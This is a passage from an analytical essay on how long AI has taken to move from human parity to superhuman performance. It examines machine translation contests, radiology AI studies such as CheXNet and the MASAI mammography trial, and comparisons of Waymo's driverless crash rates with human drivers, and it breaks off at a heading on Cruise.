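Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of the same Chinese news, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators judged adequacy (whether the English kept the meaning) and fluency (whether it read well). They preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents.

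For example, a Chinese article might introduce a mayor, Ms Li, and then leave out the subject of the next sentence, as Chinese often does. A system that translates each sentence separately might write "He resigned on Monday". A judge who sees only that sentence would have no reason to mark it down, but anyone reading the whole article would notice the mistake.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the test's source texts and judges. Some of the Chinese articles were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back into English. When they counted only articles originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts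 did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

Microsoft's result therefore held only under conditions that hid some of the system's errors, so 2018 is a poor starting date for measuring the time from parity to superhuman performance. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) advised researchers to use professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, and choose source texts that are not themselves translations.

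### From scores to marked errors

The organisers of the 2019 WMT contest reported "super-human" translation from English to German and parity in other directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) repeated the evaluation for three directions with more context and more skilled judges. The results supported only the claim of parity from English to German.

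In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to mark each error in the output of systems from the 2020 contest and label it by type and severity. In this method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a formula then adds up the penalties. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly favoured human translations.

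WMT adopted MQM for some language pairs and had translators mark the human translation as if it were another competitor. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected its rankings:

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two translations) |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
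| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two translations) |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

A system can outrank a human translator because the human did a poor job. In the 2023 Chinese-to-English test, annotators found at least one error in 87% of the human translation's segments. The 2024 Spanish result is more convincing because annotators found errors in only 19% of the human segments, the lowest share in the table, and seven systems still ranked higher than the human translation.

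### The 2025 results by language

For 2025, the WMT organisers chose harder news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 language pairs with a human translation. In 13 of them, judges saw the translation in context, marked errors and then scored each segment from 0 to 100. The other two used MQM penalties, where a score closer to zero is better.

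| Languages | Human | Best system | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Online crowd |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | Translators |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | Translators |
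| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Online crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Online crowd |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, students and others |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Online crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, students and others |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Online crowd |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Translators or linguists |
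| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, students and others |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Online crowd |

The human translation was significantly better than every system in five language pairs and statistically tied for first in Korean. In the other nine pairs, at least one system ranked significantly above the human translation. The Korean result would count as parity by Microsoft's definition, even though the human translation had the better score.

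The choice of judges may still matter. The human translation came first or tied for first in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists hired for that work, but in only one of the other nine. The online crowd workers were bilingual and had done well on earlier tasks, so they were not ordinary crowd workers. The groups also judged different languages and human translations from different agencies, so the table does not isolate the effect of the judges.

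English to Chinese is the clearest case of experienced judges rating a system above a professional translation. The two language pairs with Czech as the source are also good evidence. For speech, the human translators corrected the automatic transcript while watching the video, whereas the systems received the video and the uncorrected transcript. The best systems still scored higher overall.

The Russian result is weaker evidence than its 13-point gap suggests, because the human translation may have been poor. Two AI judges gave it the lowest average score of the 13 human translations they checked. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' work did not necessarily receive the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. The Maasai scores are little help in assessing parity, because judges found both the human and machine translations largely unusable.

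A machine translation researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 Serbian documents and again rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above the human translation. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Judges who only mark errors give no credit for these. The passages made up about 4.2% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a smaller system, had the most at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes.

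Literary text received the highest scores in 2025, but those scores are little evidence of parity with good literary translators. The English source was two chapters of an amateur story, and a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

### The 2026 results

Systems improved between 2024 and 2026, but the human translations did better against them in the later tests. For example, the human translation between Japanese and Chinese went from second place in 2024 to a significant lead in 2025. Harder texts and better human translators could each explain this.

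*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 rankings from the judges' published ratings. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries across 16 language pairs. The comparison is imperfect because human translations existed for only six of the pairs and judges rated different systems on different texts. The human translators may therefore have had easier material.

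The contest also included translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft. These ranked eighth when every segment counted equally, below six of the competing systems. They ranked second when every document counted equally, which gives much more weight to speech. It would be a sign of clear superiority if an expert's corrections no longer improved a machine's translation, but the 2026 rankings support different conclusions depending on the averaging method.

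Automatic scoring cannot settle the matter. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an AI judge that ranked the corrected drafts first, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. Human judges had ranked translation from scratch first. Automatic scores were also misleading in 2025, when Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one of the automatic rankings but did considerably worse with human judges. Its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it.

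### Parity without clear superiority

By 2025, the best systems had at least matched agency translations from English into German, Spanish, Chinese, Czech, Ukrainian and Serbian, and from Czech into German and Ukrainian. The evidence covers general texts such as news, social media posts and transcribed speech. The systems probably also matched the translations into Bhojpuri and Russian, though the Russian comparison is doubtful. They had not matched the human translations into Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese or Egyptian Arabic, or from Japanese into Chinese.

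None of these results shows clear superiority. The six-point lead in English to Chinese is an average, and the human translations of many passages could still be better. The scale also leaves little room for a larger lead where the human translation already scores around 90. A system that beats one agency's translation may not match the best translators, whose work WMT does not test separately.

### The length of the interval

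| Languages and evidence | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, accepting Microsoft's claim | March 2018 | Not shown | more than 8 years, open |
| Chinese to English, rejecting it | By 2023, against a weak human translation | Not shown | at least 3 years, open |
| English to German, accepting the 2019 parity result | 2019 | Not shown | more than 7 years, open |
| English to German and Spanish, by MQM rank | 2024 | Not shown | about 2 years, open |
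| English to Chinese | Between 2022 and 2025 | Not shown | at least 1 year, open |
| English to Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese | Not reached in 2025 | None | not begun |

The best-supported starting date is 2024, when systems ranked above the human translation in all three MQM tests. The 2019 date for German is less certain because professional annotators ranked human translations first again in 2022 and 2023. All of these dates are based on comparisons with agency translators. If parity means matching the best translators, the interval may not have begun in any language.

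## Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near* quotes the talk. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other AI researchers on stage pushed back.

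The five years in Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists ended in 2021, and ten years have now passed too. Demand for human radiologists was at an all-time high in September 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Hinton admitted his mistake that year. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he had meant only image analysis, and that he now says he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

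The prediction is ambiguous even when restricted to images. Most claims of parity in radiology have concerned finding one disease in one collection of images, and a program that matches radiologists on that task might do much worse on scans from another hospital. Even a program that read every scan well would do only part of a radiologist's job.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

The best-known claim came a year after Hinton's talk. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on about 99,000 X-rays from a public collection of 112,120. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled 420 other images from the collection.

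Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the readers by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that show the disease) and recall (the share of diseased images that the reader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best radiologist | 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |
| Average of the four radiologists | 0.387 |
| Weakest radiologist | 0.356 |

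CheXNet's lead over the radiologists' average score was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. One of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet. Mousa writes that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, which somewhat overstates this result.

The scores also measure agreement instead of accuracy, because nobody had established which of the patients really had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated each reader's labels as the truth in turn. They scored CheXNet against the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. A quarter of the average radiologist's score therefore comes from agreement with CheXNet, and the rest from agreement with colleagues:

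0.387 = ¼ × 0.435 + ¾ × 0.371

The radiologists' average F1 against one another was thus only about 0.37. If two readers each flag 50 images, a score of 0.37 means they flag about 18 of the same images, and CheXNet's score of 0.435 means about 22. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another. This may be because it was closer to the truth than they were, or because it had learned their average habits, including the mistakes they share.

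Critics focused on the training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner looked through many of the images in late 2017 and argued that the labels often did not match them. Many images labelled with a collapsed lung also showed the tube that doctors insert to treat it. One of the example images in the CheXNet paper shows such a patient. A program could score well on these images by finding the tube, but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

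Pneumonia is particularly hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone, because its appearance is often vague and doctors usually also consider symptoms such as fever and cough. The radiologists in the test had no information about the patients and saw only the frontal view, although Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a view from the side. CheXNet had the same restrictions, so the comparison was fair in that sense, but it shows parity only with radiologists who lacked information they would normally use.

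### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

CheXNet's training and test images came from the same collection. Testing a system on data from somewhere else, known as external validation, often gives worse results. Models trained on standard collections lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in other hospitals, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. Several things change at once when a program moves:

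1. The scanners differ. Machines and settings affect the contrast, sharpness and framing of an image, and the program has learned what disease looks like on the old ones.
2. The patients differ. A program trained mostly on outpatients may rarely have seen the lungs of someone who is already seriously ill with something else.
3. Shortcuts stop working. In training, a network uses anything in the image that helps predict the label. If one hospital treats sicker patients and puts its own metal marker on each X-ray, the marker predicts disease. At the next hospital the marker is missing or means something else.
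4. The disease becomes rarer or more common, which changes how far doctors can trust an alarm.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured these effects in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They scored a network by the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

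A network could also tell the two sources' X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to predict the label. Performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons.

The share of a program's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a program catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, about 82% of its alarms are correct. If 1% have it, only about 8% are. The program reads images equally well in both groups, but a doctor treating the second group would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

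### Google's eye screening in Thailand

A program can also fail before it reads an image. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed the use of a Google program in 11 Thai clinics. The program looked for eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the back of the eye. In earlier tests it had matched specialists, with sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) both above 90%.

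Nurses in the clinics took the photographs, often in rooms that were not properly dark. In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images for falling below its quality standard. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

None of this would count as an error on a benchmark of clean photographs. But the problems came from cameras, lighting and clinic routines, which people could fix. In a larger prospective study of Thai screening (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), the program caught 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while specialists reading the images caught 85%. Specificity was about the same. The first study was therefore a poor guide to what the program could eventually do, but it did show how much work was needed to turn a program that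 scored well on tests into a useful service.

### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest evidence for AI in radiology comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

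ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier reports from the trial, which found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, or about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. The reduction would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

Finding more cancers is an ambiguous result, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

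| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance that AI screening would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed by a small margin.

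The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was significant. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether finding them early may save lives or whether some were growing too slowly to matter.

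Unlike earlier studies, however, MASAI tested AI on real patients in a working screening programme and used cancers that appeared later to check the readers' accuracy. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the first completed randomised trial of its kind. The trial shows that, for most women, one radiologist with AI can do at least as well as two without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI can read them alone.

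Evidence on reading without a radiologist is thinner and mostly concerns healthy patients. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and could have cleared 28% of the normal ones without a radiologist. Those were only about 8% of all the X-rays, because the program was set to refer any doubtful X-ray to a person. The test was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on it.

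### Radiologists with AI help

Radiologists working with AI are often no more accurate than the better of the two alone, even though radiologists know things the AI does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, but the patient's history did.

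The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, even though both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them share it. MASAI may have worked partly because the AI also decided which mammograms needed a second reader, so the trial benefited from its risk scores even when radiologists ignored its marks.

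Older software had a worse record. From the early 2000s, Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, paid extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection, which used simpler methods to mark suspicious areas. Most American clinics adopted it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined the results for more than 300,000 women. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

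AI may save radiologists time more reliably than it improves their accuracy. A Mayo Clinic radiologist told the New York Times that one AI tool saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image (*Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, reprinted in The Star, 2025). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" as well as more accurate.

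### Microsoft's simulated patients

AI has a much larger lead over doctors in tests of diagnosis from written information. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science* and announced the results on its website in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

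In the test described in *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the doctor or AI sees a short summary of a case and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper answers from the full text of the case. If the case does not include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A second model rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

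Diagnosing a patient by choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order is harder than the multiple-choice examinations that AI systems now pass easily. MAI-DxO does this by having a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, its questions included one about hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

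The panel contributed less to accuracy than this example suggests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the panel, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model. The panel helped more clearly by cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735.

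The choice of physicians helped the AI. The 2025 version tested 21 generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and barred them from using references. The best of them got 41% right. The *Science* results show that references add about 14 percentage points, which would still leave a gap of 47 points between the physicians and the AI. Nobody has tested the system against a hospital team of specialists, which is how these cases are usually solved. Microsoft's researchers ask whether a team would be the fairer comparison.

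Simulation also removes much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The gatekeeper reports findings accurately and immediately, whereas a doctor has to notice a faint heart murmur, and a patient may forget a symptom or lie about it. Every patient in the *New England Journal* set had a real and unusual disease, so the study could not measure false positives, as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges. A system that favors rare diagnoses will do well on such a set, but might order needless tests for the many patients whose headaches have no serious cause.

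Other recent work broadly supports this. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, beat physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models are much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. The findings are compatible because a model can be relatively weak at making these lists and still make better ones than most doctors.

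None of these results measures whether patients do better. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* called existing benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence and asked for standard tests that reflect the complexity of real clinical work. Microsoft plans a more realistic test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where its AI tool will sort patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

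### Jobs and pay

American radiology has grown since Hinton's prediction. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Training programmes offered 1,208 places that year, 4% more than the year before. The average salary was $520,000 according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa, or $571,000 according to Fortune (2026). The lower figure is 48% above the 2015 average, though inflation accounts for most of the increase.

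These numbers refute the prediction that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, but they are weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, because demand for scans has been rising for other reasons. A research director quoted in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) says that emergency doctors order scans when they have no time for a full examination. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. If AI makes reading scans cheaper, they may order more.

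### Why AI has not replaced radiologists

The main reason for the slow start is probably that the programs never reached parity outside their own test data. The evidence for CheXNet's parity was weak even on its own images, and performance fell sharply in tests at other hospitals. This explanation is less convincing for breast screening today, because the AI in the MASAI trial worked on real patients.

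AI may also have reached parity on too few tasks to replace radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but a typical one detects only a few conditions in one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Mousa. If AI did all of that work instantly and perfectly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1 / 0.64). Growth in demand could absorb that gain over a decade or so without anyone having to lose a job.

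The third explanation is that institutions have held AI back. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. Insurers generally pay a physician for reading a scan and pay nothing extra if the hospital has bought an AI tool, so the tool has to pay for itself by saving time.

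Liability is another reason for caution. More than 38% of radiologists have faced a malpractice suit, according to a 2024 survey that Issue Number One cites. A hospital that let a program read scans alone would have to find someone other than a radiologist to take on the risk of being sued.

Laws against autonomous reading cannot explain why only about half of American radiologists use AI, since they are free to use it as an assistant. If the tools saved much time or caught many more cancers in ordinary practice, more radiologists would presumably want them, even without extra payment. Payment rules can hold back a tool that works, but they can just as easily spread one that does not, as the history of computer-aided detection shows. The limited range of the tools therefore seems the best explanation for the limited use of AI in most of radiology. Institutions probably matter most in breast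 screening, where the evidence for AI is strongest and the law still requires a human reader.

### The length of the interval

| Task | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on CheXNet's test images, accepting the claim | CheXNet scores close to the best of four radiologists, November 2017 | Not shown | about 9 years, open |
| Pneumonia in X-rays from other hospitals | Not shown | None | not begun |
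| Screening mammograms, AI alone | Not shown; MASAI tested AI with radiologists | None | not begun |
| Very hard written cases, against generalists | Before 2025; AI was already ahead when first tested | 81.9% against 41% for the best physician, June 2025 | unmeasured |
| The whole job of a radiologist | Not reached | None | not begun |

AI has not yet reached parity with radiologists at their job, so there is no interval between parity and superhuman performance to measure. Accepting CheXNet's result would make it look as if AI had stayed near the human level for nine years.

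Diagnosis from written cases looks more like the fields where AI went quickly from parity to clear superhuman performance. If AI reached parity when GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, the transition took about a year at most, because GPT-4o already outscored the best of the 21 physicians in Microsoft's comparison. But those physicians were generalists working without references. If parity means matching teams of specialists, AI may not have reached it yet.

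## Driverless cars

Driverless cars face a more direct test than AI in radiology, where most tests compare a program with a label or with another doctor. This is because driverless cars' mistakes can injure people and American companies have to report their crashes. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet must drive many millions of miles before anyone can tell whether it is safer than human drivers.

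Parity here means having as many crashes of a given severity per million miles as human drivers in the same places on the same kinds of road. The human rate includes everyone who drives there, even drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the standard is much lower than in chess and Go, where programs had to beat champions.

Developers expected driverless cars to arrive much sooner than they did. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in Phoenix.

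### How to compare crash rates

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its cars and human drivers. The result depends on four choices:

1. **Place.** By Waymo's estimate, people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
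2. **Under-reporting.** About 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo raises the human injury rate by 47% to correct for this (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Its latest figure is 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would be about 74% without the correction.
3. **Severity.** Scratches and dents are common, but people often don't report them. Records of serious injuries are more complete, but there are far fewer cases. Waymo reports crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or death.
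4. **Blame.** Waymo counts every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged that its car was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Comparisons can also go wrong by mixing crashes per mile with crashed cars per mile. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A company counts each of its own crashed cars, so comparing its figures with human crashes per mile would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

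### Why it takes so many miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has the same death rate as people, its chance of driving a given distance without a death is about:

chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers requires the chance of seeing no deaths at the human death rate to fall to 5%. That happens when the death rate times the miles driven equals about 3, so the fleet needs to drive 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

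A fleet with one fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to pass. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet 20% safer than people would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are much quicker to study, because 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

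The national death rate is only a rough benchmark for city taxis. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. To show that it was safer than those drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without being in a fatal crash. Waymo has driven about twice as far, but it does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven enough to compare them. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers with the average rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

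### Waymo's record

Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. In both periods, trained drivers sat ready to take over, so the results reflect the performance of car and driver together. Waymo's fully driverless cars covered only 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020.

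*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, found no reported injuries in the first million driverless miles. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because at Waymo's estimate of the human rate in Phoenix, people would average about two injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 14% of the time.

The first comparison with a useful number of miles came in December 2023, when Waymo (2023) announced that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The published study revised these figures to 80% and 55%. At Waymo's current estimates of human crash rates, an 80% reduction over that distance means about three to five injury crashes, so few that the true reduction could have been nearer 50%.

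A second study covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The table includes a smaller set of miles from about the same period, described in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The confidence intervals are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rates as exact.

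| Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million, study published 2024 | Any injury | 80% | very wide |
| 44 million in two cities, to December 2024 | Airbag deployment | 83% | 71–91% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag deployment | 82% | 77–85% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

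The last row compares three Waymo crashes with about 58 expected of human drivers.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has barely changed since 2023, whereas chess programs kept pulling further ahead of people for years after parity. One reason is that each total includes all the earlier miles, which hides recent improvement. Another is that a driver can't prevent every crash caused by other people's mistakes. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found that another vehicle usually ran into the Waymo. Without these collisions, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 89%.

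### Independent checks

Waymo's employees wrote most of these analyses, and the company has an interest in the result. But its main studies went through peer review, and it publishes the data other researchers need to repeat its calculations.

The most useful check is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers. They read descriptions of the driverless crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

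The two methods disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer. Waymo's estimate of the human injury crash rate in the city is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for under-reporting explains some of the difference. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Even against the lower human rate, Waymo's latest figure for San Francisco would be 47% fewer injury crashes. The size of the reduction is therefore much less certain than the fact that there is one.

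Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang compared the share of driverless and human-driven crashes that injured someone, and attributed about 42% of the gap to empty vehicles. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's whole lead, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

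Even outside researchers depend on the companies' own crash descriptions. When Jang used a language model to read them, the model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which damage data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but the companies' wording could mislead them too.

Part of Waymo's advantage might also come from its new cars, which have better brakes and safety features. Waymo cites a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so the age of the cars made little difference.

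### Cruise

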